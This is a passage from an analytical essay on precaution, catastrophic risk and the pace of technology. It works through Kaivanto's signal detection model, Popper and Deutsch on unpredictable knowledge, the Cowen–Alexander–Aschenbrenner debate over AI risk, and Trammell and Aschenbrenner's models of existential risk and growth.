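- going ahead: benefits − 0.01 × ∞ = −∞
- stopping: benefits − 0.001 × ∞ = −∞.

The two options rank equally, even though stopping is ten times safer. Assigning an infinite cost, which was meant to make safety decisive, makes it impossible to compare them. Maximin fails in a similar way. Phillips-Robins observes that no policy rules out the worst possible pandemic, so maximin can't help an official choose among vaccines, surveillance and stricter laboratory rules.

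One repair is to choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and consider benefits only to break ties. This rule correctly favors stopping. But it also lets the smallest difference in risk outweigh everything else, so a government would have to turn down a malaria cure that raised the chance of ruin by one in a trillion.

This repair also depends on considering the whole future. A civilisation that faces a constant 0.1 per cent risk of ruin per century will be ruined sooner or later. Suppose it could take a single step that carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin, after which the background risk would fall by a tenth every century. The step is reckless if only the present century counts, but it gives the civilisation a 98 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with none if it doesn't take the step. Nobody knows whether any real technology offers such a trade-off, but a rule against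 every step that risks ruin would forbid even one that did.

The other repair is to treat ruin as a very large but finite loss. Phillips-Robins prefers this, partly because people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. An extra risk is then worth taking if the benefit exceeds the increase in the chance of ruin multiplied by the loss. But the loss is so large that even tiny risks matter. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-billion increase in risk is as bad as ten million deaths, and nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion by argument alone. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, and if a suggestion like that is enough to close a laboratory, anyone can close one.

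Phillips-Robins suggests two safeguards. Officials should become more sceptical as claims grow more extravagant, because a claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim that it will save ten. When a calculation depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, officials should also have to explain convincingly, in words, how the loss would happen. They can easily do this for an engineered pandemic but not for the possibility that some unnamed future invention will destroy the world, so the ruin argument supports measures against known dangers much better than it supports slowing technology in general.

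### False alarms and missed hazards

Regulators can err by stopping something harmless (a false alarm, or type I error) or by allowing something harmful (a missed hazard, or type II error). Supporters of precaution worry mostly about missed hazards, and opponents mostly about false alarms.

Since 2013 a group of European companies has promoted an innovation principle as a counterweight to the precautionary one. Under this principle, European institutions considering a new rule should ensure that its effect on innovation is "fully assessed and addressed". Some critics see this as a way for lobbyists to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto thinks it depends on whether "addressed" means that officials must count the benefits a false alarm would destroy or, more strongly, that they must prevent every such loss. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, took the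 stronger kind of position in 2019 when it argued that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back its concrete benefits. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle, since each treats one kind of mistake as intolerable and ignores the other.

The weak forms of the two principles are compatible, and Kaivanto shows how with a model from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics. Treat the scientific evidence about a technology as a score. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so the regulator must choose a cut-off above which to intervene. The best cut-off depends on the ratio

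*R* = (chance that it is harmless × loss from a false alarm) ÷ (chance that it is harmful × loss from a missed hazard).

In the red zone, where *R* is very low, the precautionary principle applies and the regulator should intervene almost regardless of what the next study finds. In the green zone, where *R* is very high, the regulator should allow the technology almost regardless of the evidence. In the amber zone between them, new evidence could change the decision, so it makes sense to wait and monitor.

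The borders of the zones depend on how well science can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. In Kaivanto's main illustration, the science is so poor that, given one technology of each kind, it would score the harmful one higher only 56 per cent of the time. The equations then put the red zone below a ratio of about 0.57 and the green zone above about 1.75. With better science, which ranks the pair correctly 76 per cent of the time, the red zone lies below about 0.04 and the green zone above about 23.

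Suppose that wrongly banning a technology would cost $10 billion and wrongly allowing it would cost $1,000 billion. If the chance that it is harmful is 2 per cent, *R* is (0.98 × 10) ÷ (0.02 × 1,000), or 0.49. With poor science, that is red. A 1 per cent chance gives 0.99, which is amber, and a 0.5 per cent chance gives 1.99, which is green. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a new technology, so the colour would depend on whose estimate the regulator used. With the better science, all three cases are amber, and the regulator would do best to look at the evidence.

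A milder measure can give a very different answer for the same technology. When the chance of harm was half a per cent, a ban made no sense. But a screening rule that would prevent half of the damage, and would cost only $0.5 billion if the technology proved harmless, has a ratio of (0.995 × 0.5) ÷ (0.005 × 500), or about 0.2. That is well inside the red zone even though the science is poor, so the regulator should adopt screening at once and leave the technology legal. Kaivanto therefore insists that nobody can say whether precaution is justified without specifying the measure, and adds a final check that the measure's benefits exceed its costs. Much of the quarrel between dynamists and advocates of existential security comes from arguing about caution in general instead of specific measures.

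The model may also explain why that quarrel is so bitter. If people think the science cannot tell harmful technologies from harmless ones at all, the amber zone disappears. Anyone who puts *R* slightly below one will then want a ban, anyone who puts it slightly above one will want no restrictions, and no study will change their minds.

Kaivanto assumes that costs are finite and comparable, so the model does not work for anyone who regards extinction as infinitely bad. Even with finite costs, a regulator who counted all of Bostrom's future lives would put almost every technology in the red zone, while one who counted only the living would put far fewer there. The borders also depend on how often the regulator is willing to be surprised by the evidence, which is about 0.3 per cent of the time in Kaivanto's illustration. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over all of these numbers.

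### Sandboxes and general-purpose AI

In the amber zone, regulators need a way to learn about a technology without exposing everybody to it. Many use a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries a product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while officials watch and may relax some of the normal rules. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide. In May 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI used as a medical device. The European Union's AI Act, as passed that year, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026.

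Dynamists have good reason to like sandboxes. The limits on time and scale keep the harm from a missed hazard low during the trial, so officials can allow the trial without first demanding proof of safety. Companies learn which changes would make their product acceptable, and officials learn which of their rules are pointless.

Kaivanto doubts that this can work for general-purpose AI models. To calculate *R*, a regulator has to know what a product is for and what could go wrong. An AI system that reads X-rays has one use, and doctors can list its likely errors. But a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, and some of its users will be careless or criminal. People can also combine it with other tools in ways that neither the company nor the regulator foresaw. Some models run on private computers and cross borders easily, so the limits on scale may not hold after the trial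 ends.

The objection is strong against any sandbox that claims to certify a general-purpose model as safe for everything, but weaker against a test for one named danger, such as help with making biological weapons. Officials can weigh that danger against the drawbacks of a particular remedy, such as withholding the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The estimates would be rough, but officials would at least know what they were estimating. Such a test would still miss dangers nobody had thought to look for.

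## Unpredictable knowledge as an objection to precaution: Popper, Deutsch and Cowen

People cannot test for dangers they have not thought of or list remedies they have not yet invented. Several critics of precaution build their case on the second point, arguing that because future knowledge is unpredictable, long-range fears about technology have little basis, and people should keep developing it and solve problems as they appear. The argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it mainly against Marxists.

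### Popper's five statements

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacked historicism, his name for the belief that social science should predict the course of history by discovering its laws. One of his main examples was Marx's prediction that communism would replace capitalism. Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes Popper's five-step summary of his refutation of historicism.

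1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore mistaken.

Popper considered the second statement decisive. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who had predicted the content of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then. Popper gave a longer proof in another book, crediting the technique to Alan Turing. The proof's conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

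Popper's argument rules out only predictions of events that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. He thought economists could still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and test their theories that way. He also explained that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while modern society is none of these.

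Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second statement is true only by definition, because Popper counts as future knowledge only what nobody knows yet. The essay compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The writer would happily bet that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, but bases this on experience rather than logic.

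The same essay mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. Such partial foresight is often enough for a warning. A bank that expects thieves to learn to open its safe one day can buy a better safe without knowing what method they will use.

### Deutsch's principle of optimism

Deutsch, who describes his philosophy as footnotes to Popper, turned the argument against precaution in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The book's central claim, as quoted in Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, is that "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". He reasons that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it can make it technically impossible. For example, a sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health. So unless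 a brain injury has destroyed the person's personality, there is a cure, and doctors who fail to cure the patient do not know enough.

Deutsch, in *The Bright Side*, a magazine extract from the book, calls this optimism a way of explaining failure, not a forecast that things will go well. He tells the story of a prisoner who escapes execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. When a fellow prisoner asks why he made such a bargain, he answers that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, he himself might die, or the horse might talk. He might also think of a trick, an escape or a better offer, any of which would save him. Because he cannot know today which idea will save him, he shouldn't plan as if no such idea will ever exist.

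The book describes two opposite mistakes. Blind optimism means proceeding "as if one knows that the bad outcomes will not happen". Blind pessimism, which Deutsch says people often call the precautionary principle, means "avoiding everything not known to be safe". He says nobody seriously advocates either as a universal policy, but their assumptions influence people's plans. Blackwelder's testimony to the US Senate comes close to blind pessimism, but the Rio wording does not.

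Deutsch's main objection is that precaution assumes present knowledge is adequate. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2019), Alan Forrester applies this objection to Taleb's work. He argues that a ban on new things makes sense only if the old ones are basically sound, but existing knowledge is full of errors, some of which might destroy civilisation. Deutsch also argues from history that the civilisations that failed were so poor and ignorant that caution about innovation could only hurt them. People who think the present is an exception cannot be sure of it, so applying the precautionary principle consistently would mean innovating.

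This is a very good argument against general stasis. Forrester's example is the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population. Medieval people could do little about it because they did not know what it was, and a society that stopped biological research now would stay exposed to the next plague. But a rule that makes DNA firms check their orders doesn't stop that research, and people can support it without believing that present knowledge is adequate. The historical comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, since early civilisations could ruin only themselves, and people elsewhere carried on. Forrester argues that human mistakes can have arbitrarily large consequences, and if so, the next invention might be one of those mistakes.

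Deutsch himself states a further limit to the principle of optimism. When people fail, he writes, it is always because "we did not know enough, in time". Physics may guarantee that a remedy exists, but not that anyone will find it before the harm is done. *Fallible Pieces* raises the case of a terrorist group that learns to make nuclear weapons. Deutsch could correctly answer that the victims lacked the knowledge to stop the group, but this would be equally true whether they learned it the day before the attack or the day after. Knowledge also costs money. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, a generally admiring review, John Horgan (2025) points out that physics has stalled partly because taxpayers no longer want to pay for gigantic particle accelerators.

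The prisoner's bargain looks wiser than it would be for most people because he was going to die anyway, so almost any surprise could only help him. For a free man offered a bag of gold to stake his life on a talking horse, the same uncertainty would be a reason to refuse. Deutsch's story therefore applies much better to a civilisation that expects to perish unless it finds something new than to one deciding whether to take on a new danger.

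### Whether ignorance makes people too pessimistic

Deutsch thinks that surprises will mostly be good, because people can see the problems that their present knowledge implies but not the solutions that later knowledge will bring. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of his 2011 talk in Oxford, reports his view that serious attempts to predict the unknowable "are going to be biased towards bad outcomes". He also thinks it invalid to assign probabilities to unknowable outcomes at all.

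One of his examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that the important laws of physics had all been discovered and that the chance of new discoveries overturning them was exceedingly remote. Michelson had never conceived of relativity or quantum theory, so he could not have weighed how likely they were. The example is a good one, but it doesn't show a bias towards gloom, because Michelson's ignorance of twentieth-century physics kept him from foreseeing the hydrogen bomb as well as radiotherapy.

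Readers of the summary also objected that people who know their estimates are too pessimistic can raise them until they no longer expect to be wrong in a particular direction. For instance, they can add some probability that a technology nobody has thought of yet will remove the problem. Deutsch would reply that this probability is meaningless. But then he can't say that the forecasts are biased towards pessimism, since a bias is a departure from some better estimate.

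### Masrani against longtermism

Masrani uses Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority. He says its supporters are historicists who predict the future of humanity from trends. His clearest target is a table of six estimates of the number of future lives, in a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Each estimate multiplies a number of centuries by a number of lives per century. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as other mammal species, the result is 10^4 × 10^10 = 10^14 lives. If digital minds fill the Milky Way, it is 10^11 × 10^34 = 10^45. Masrani says that giving six estimates means making a mistake six times instead of once.

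Max Daniel, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had replied to an earlier post in the series. He accepted that Popper might be right in some technical sense of "predict", but doubted that people need to predict in that sense to make plans. He pointed out that climate policy also depends on things Popper would call unpredictable, including how people will adapt and how good batteries and carbon capture will become, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore the climate. He argued that if climate policy can rely on conditional predictions, so can longtermism, and that AI safety and climate change differ only in degree.

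Masrani answers that climate and AI forecasts do differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on physical laws and AI forecasts rest on trends. The greenhouse effect will still operate in 2100, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a trend and can stop. A child who grows one foot in its first year and two in its second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks *The Population Bomb* made this mistake in its failed forecasts of famine, which assumed that population would keep growing exponentially and that farming would not improve.

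The distinction is sound, but it doesn't separate the two subjects as neatly as Masrani wants. Warming by 2100 depends on physics but also on how much fuel people burn, which can't be predicted from any law. In an appendix, Masrani accepts the forecaster Nate Silver's doubts about detailed climate predictions 80 or 100 years ahead, which leaves only the broad physical conclusions secure. Some warnings about technology rest on equally secure science rather than on trends, such as a virologist's warning that a certain mutation would help a virus spread between people. Some trends also last long enough to matter. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction, but by early 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander thought that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies" as AGI.

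Masrani also makes a moral objection, which draws on Popper's account of why he briefly supported the communists as a young man. Popper had accepted that if science proves that socialism must come, then anyone who resists it shares the blame for the resulting violence, and a decent person must help it along. Masrani thinks longtermists reason the same way when they promise a glorious future and tell people that everything else can wait. The comparison fits badly in that Marxists thought their future was inevitable, while Ord wrote *The Precipice* because he thinks humanity may not have a future at all. A warning that people can act on is a conditional prediction, which Popper allowed. The objection has more force against anyone who uses 10^45 future lives to justify neglecting people who are sick now.

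Michael Aird gave a different reply in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)* (MichaelA, 2021). In his first post, Masrani had argued from the mathematics of infinity that the expected size of the future is undefined. Aird wrote that this "proves too much", since it implies that nobody can predict anything, when people plainly predict many things better than chance. He also noted that Greaves and MacAskill do not rely on infinities, and that a longtermist might decide to work on speeding up progress instead of preventing extinction. These points seriously weaken the argument in Masrani's first post, but they do much less against Popper, who never claimed that all prediction was impossible.

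Popper's argument still counts heavily against the largest estimates. The two estimates above differ by a factor of 10^31, and the choice between them depends on technologies that nobody knows how to build. A government that wants to prevent a pandemic in the next ten years does not need either estimate to do so.

### Cowen takes the plunge

The economist Tyler Cowen made a looser version of the argument in March 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology, and that AI was about to end this. He compared AI with the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion.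 Nobody foresaw these effects at the start, he argued, and anyone redoing history would still take the press "in a heartbeat".

Cowen concluded that the right response to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He distrusted long chains of argument about the subject. In his view, destruction is easier to describe than how a changed world would keep functioning, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue. He still wanted research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

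He had separate reasons for concluding that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He thought stability was ending anyway, with "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table", so the only question was whether people would gain anything from the change. He expected AI to bring immense benefits and to help with other existential risks. He also thought that China might build it first if America waited, and that no international agreement was possible.

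Cowen may be right that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that cooperation will fail and that a Chinese lead would be worse, but these are predictions about a radically new technology. If nobody can make such predictions, Cowen can't either. Without them, his agnosticism gives no reason to plunge ahead or to wait.

The best-known reply is Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Having no idea what it might do would not reassure anyone.

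Alexander then tried three ways of making Cowen's argument work, and rejected them all. The first was that inventions so rarely kill everybody that people should assume AI won't. He replied that this depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed off humanity, but a more intelligent species of human or near-human has appeared about a dozen times and, by his count, wiped out its predecessor each time. The second was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1 per cent chance. He objected that anyone can shorten or lengthen such a list, and that nothing makes the items on it equally likely. The third was that people should treat whatever nobody has proved as false. His own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 33 per cent.

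Alexander's criticism of the list is right, but it also counts against a rule he recommends later in the post, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50 per cent each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Total uncertainty doesn't support any number, so Alexander's 33 per cent has to rest on particular arguments about AI, as he would agree.

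He also said little about Cowen's claim that stasis was not available. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at a conference, addressed it in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He accepted that AI development would go ahead and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, but he denied that this settled how to proceed. He argued that an AI able to do the work of a hundred million researchers would be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that nobody yet had a convincing way to control one. He pointed to the false alarms of the Cold War, which were frightening without a nine-part argument. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over 20 years, and proposed a huge research programme on alignment and independent tests that AI companies would agree not to ignore.

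Aschenbrenner also questioned Cowen's record. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts of advanced AI made his head hurt, but AI then advanced quickly. Many of the people who had expected this were building the systems and were also worried about controlling them. Their correct forecast is some evidence that they understand AI, though it is easier to predict that a model will improve than to predict what society will do with it. Aschenbrenner also drew a comparison with the start of the covid pandemic. As he remembered it, the German health minister went within about two days from saying that nothing needed doing because covid was no threat to saying that nothing needed doing because it was inevitable. Cowen's claim that stasis is over, taken alone, could lead to the same shift from dismissing a risk to accepting it as inevitable.

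### Whether the remedy or the harm arrives first

We cannot predict future knowledge, so we cannot foresee the remedies or the hazards it will bring. Basing a policy on this requires a further premise about whether the remedy or the hazard will arrive first, and that depends on how people produce the remedy.

Suppose a new technology would cause a disaster three years after its release, and a defence would take five years of research. If people release the technology today, the disaster will come before the defence is ready. If they delay the release by three years and researchers can work on the defence in the meantime, the defence will be ready in year five, a year before the disaster would have happened. But if researchers can't begin until the technology is in use, the disaster will come in year six and the defence in year eight, so the delay only postpones the disaster by three years.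 And if people delay the release by halving the pace of all research, the defence will take ten years and will again be too late.

During the covid pandemic, delaying infections gave scientists time to learn how to make a vaccine. Aschenbrenner describes the sensible policy as speeding up vaccines while using masks and voluntary distancing to hold the virus back. Suppose a million people will each catch a disease once, and it kills 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. A vaccine would cut the deaths to 1,000, so delaying the infections until it is ready saves 9,000 lives. If the vaccine has only a one in three chance of working, delay saves 3,000 lives on average, and if it has no chance, delay only postpones the deaths. Nobody in early 2020 knew exactly how to make a covid vaccine, but scientists had made vaccines against many other viruses, so they had good reason to expect one without having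 to predict what it would contain. The restrictions that helped were those that slowed the virus and left the laboratories open.

The first weeks of the same pandemic provide a contrary example. Alexander recalls that before anyone had studied whether the new virus spread between people, some doctors said there was no evidence that it did, and opposed quarantine for that reason. Suppose that 50 people have arrived in a country with such a virus, that cases double every six days, and that a convincing study takes six weeks. By then, the 50 cases have doubled seven times, to 6,400. If each infected person has had 20 close contacts, officials could have traced and isolated 1,000 people at the beginning, but would now have to find 128,000. Scientists have corrected the error, as Popper and Deutsch would hope, but in the meantime the country has lost the least disruptive remedy. If the virus had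 turned out to be harmless, acting early would have inconvenienced 1,000 people for nothing.

It is hard to say which of these cases AI resembles. In 2023 Aschenbrenner opposed a six-month pause because alignment research was going too badly for the extra time to help much. He also expected companies to use the time to prepare larger training runs. He thought a pause might be worth more later, with more researchers on the problem and more capable models to help them. Bostrom's models, which count only people now alive, also tend to favour a short pause near the end. Both views assume that some of the knowledge needed for safety comes from building the systems. If researchers could find most of it beforehand, it would make sense to stop earlier, but there would be no reason to pause at all if they could find none of it.

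### Plans that later knowledge can correct

Popper's practical conclusion was to proceed in small steps rather than plunge ahead. He thought large-scale plans for society were bound to fail because planners cannot allow for what people will learn while the plan is under way. He preferred "piecemeal social engineering", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as pursuing one specific goal at a time, so that people can see whether a measure has had bad side effects and correct it. He also wanted governments to concentrate on reducing suffering and leave happiness to individuals.

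Preventing a named kind of catastrophe fits this advice better than the critics suggest, since the goal is specific and removes an evil without prescribing an ideal. The long reflection fits it badly. In a passage that Masrani quotes, Ord says the reflection's ultimate aim would be "a final answer" about the best kind of future for humanity, and he compares existential security and the reflection to designing a constitution. Popper and Deutsch would deny that any answer could be final. They would object similarly to an AI treaty with no end date and no way of responding to new evidence, however much its drafters know about AI today.

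Popper's argument is therefore another reason to prefer rules that lapse or governments must review. It applies equally to people who want faster technological progress. A laboratory that publishes instructions for making a deadly virus commits everyone to its present judgement of the risk, and it cannot take the instructions back when it learns more.

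## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total catastrophic risk

A government that follows Popper's advice and keeps its plans open to correction still has to decide how fast technology should advance. Going slowly can prolong a danger, even though it looks cautious. If weapons that could destroy civilisation already exist, and further progress would make people safe from them, every year of delay is another year of exposure. Several economists and philosophers have modelled this idea mathematically, and their models give accelerationists their strongest formal argument.

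### The price of ten years' delay

State risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, while countries keep nuclear weapons on alert, there is some chance each year of an accidental war. Transition risk comes from a single change from one condition to another, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) credits the distinction to Bostrom, who used the term "step risk", and the newer term "transition risk" to Ord.

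Slowing down adds to state risk and leaves transition risk as it was, unless people use the extra time to make the transition safer. Suppose that state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and that superintelligence would end it. The chance of a catastrophe during a ten-year delay is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01,

or about one percentage point. The delay therefore pays only if it cuts the transition risk by more than about one point. A cut from 10 per cent to 5 would easily justify it, but a cut from 10 to 9.5 would not.

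The risk added by the delay depends on how much safety the new technology brings. If superintelligence would remove only half of the state risk, the delay adds half a point. If it would remove none, the delay adds no risk, and even a tiny cut in the transition risk is worth waiting for. So anyone who wants to speed up a technology because the present is dangerous has to show that the technology would make the world less dangerous.

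### Going faster through the same dangers

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) begins with a world in which the chance of catastrophe each year, called the hazard rate, depends only on the level of technology. Each level adds to the total risk in proportion to its hazard rate and the time people spend at that level. Faster growth shortens that time, so each level adds less risk.

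Suppose a civilisation must pass through three stages of 50 years each, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year, and will be safe afterwards. The hazards add up to 0.25 over the 150 years, so its chance of survival is e^−0.25, or 78 per cent. At twice the speed, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 88 per cent. People living through the acceleration might well think it reckless, because the most dangerous stage would begin after 25 years instead of 50.

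In this model, stopping growth is the worst choice, because even a small hazard eventually leads to catastrophe if it persists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and repeating the century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner wrote more bluntly that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", in a passage quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*.

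A reader of that post suspected that the argument fails if the peak of danger is high enough. A high peak is a reason to cross quickly if people are going to cross it anyway, but they might prefer never to reach it. Suppose that stopping now would leave a 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, while going on carries a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century, followed by perfect safety. Stopping gives a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years, against 50 per cent for going on, but only going on offers any chance of surviving indefinitely. The case against stagnation can therefore depend on caring about the very distant future, which makes it an awkward argument for critics of longtermism such as Masrani.

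### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Nothing in the simple model explains why the danger should ever end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model tries to, by letting people pay for safety. Its hazard function is

hazard rate = *δ* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*.

*A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous product or paying for pandemic detection. The constant *δ* sets the general level of danger. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if *x* stays the same. But if people keep consuming only as much as before, *x* falls by half, which by itself would divide the hazard by four, so the two effects together halve the hazard.

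Whether people choose to do this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. When *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and when *γ* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. A poor society accepts new risks because it values extra consumption highly, but as it grows richer, it values extra consumption less and has a more valuable future to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that catastrophe is eventually certain if *γ* is 1 or less, but that if *γ* is above 1, as they think the evidence suggests, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting indefinitely.

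The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines slowly. Humanity's simulated chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and gaining ten years of progress at once would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

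That result favours acceleration, but the effect is small. On the same figures, slowing all technology by a year would raise the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A safety measure that caused such a delay would need only modest success to be worth adopting.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. It is less clear that people will pay to prevent extinction. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on this in 2020, roughly 0.0001 per cent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the figure is much too low, since it leaves out what people give up because of regulation. Even so, spending falls far short of what would be worthwhile if Charles Jones, an economist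 at Stanford, is right. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh reported Jones's finding that spending 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI's existential risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's main calculation on that basis, the justified share was above 8 per cent.

Rivalry could also keep spending on dangerous technology high. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries which fear conquest will keep building dangerous weapons however rich they become. In one scenario from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard keeps rising as consumption grows, because safety measures never catch up. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run, and faster growth makes it happen sooner.

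### Whether the danger is temporary

The time of perils hypothesis holds that today's risk is unusually high but will not last. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) divides it into two claims: extinction risk is higher now than ever before, and if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall permanently to a very low level. Few people dispute the first claim, but the second is much harder to defend. If Ord's estimate of one in six for this century applied to every century, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 per cent.

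The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that believers in the hypothesis rarely argue for it. He thought the best argument was an earlier version of the growth model, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), in which inventors can work on safety instead of consumer goods. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains his objection that this version ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology. Consuming less would not make an engineered virus less deadly, for example. In the 2024 version, risk depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

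Jebari and Adler expect the danger to end for a different reason. They argue that several theories of international relations predict a world system of governance, which would reduce the risk of war between great powers and end the pressure to cut corners in arms races. During the Cold War, for instance, the Soviet Union built a programme able to produce 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. The political scientist Alexander Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. Dynamists would strongly oppose a single world state, but Jebari and Adler's system could be a looser union in which separate authorities restrain one another.

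The value of acceleration depends on which explanation is right. Suppose new technology will end the danger, that reaching it will take 100 years at the present pace, and that the hazard will average 0.2 per cent a year until then. The chance of catastrophe before then is 18 per cent. Doubling the pace halves the time and reduces the chance to under 10 per cent. But suppose instead that a political settlement will end the danger, and that it will take 100 years however fast technology advances. If doubling the pace raises the average hazard to 0.4 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe rises from 18 per cent to 33 per cent.

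Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example of the same problem, in which safeguards improve at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology. In that example, speeding up technology alone reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Their main result applies only if an acceleration advances everything relevant to risk by the same amount, or if policy responds well to it.

### When the danger lies in the experiment

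Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, which suggests that the risk comes from each draw and doesn't depend on how long people live with the invention afterwards. If so, faster growth cannot reduce the total risk by shortening the time people are exposed. If a hundred experiments each carry a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent whether scientists run them over ten years or a hundred.

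Speed matters only if it changes the danger of each experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of development raised to a power *ζ*. Without any policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by 2^(*ζ* − 1). The total stays the same when *ζ* is 1, doubles when *ζ* is 2 (perhaps because hurried laboratories make more mistakes), and falls by about 30 per cent when *ζ* is a half.

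Acceleration is more likely to help when policy responds well, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Testing a city's sewage for new viruses costs the same whether it guards against one laboratory or ten, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the advantage of running many experiments at once, and they describe the overall effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous.

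*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the newest version of their paper, concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but it does not show that the world is growing too slowly now.

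### How much risk faster growth is worth

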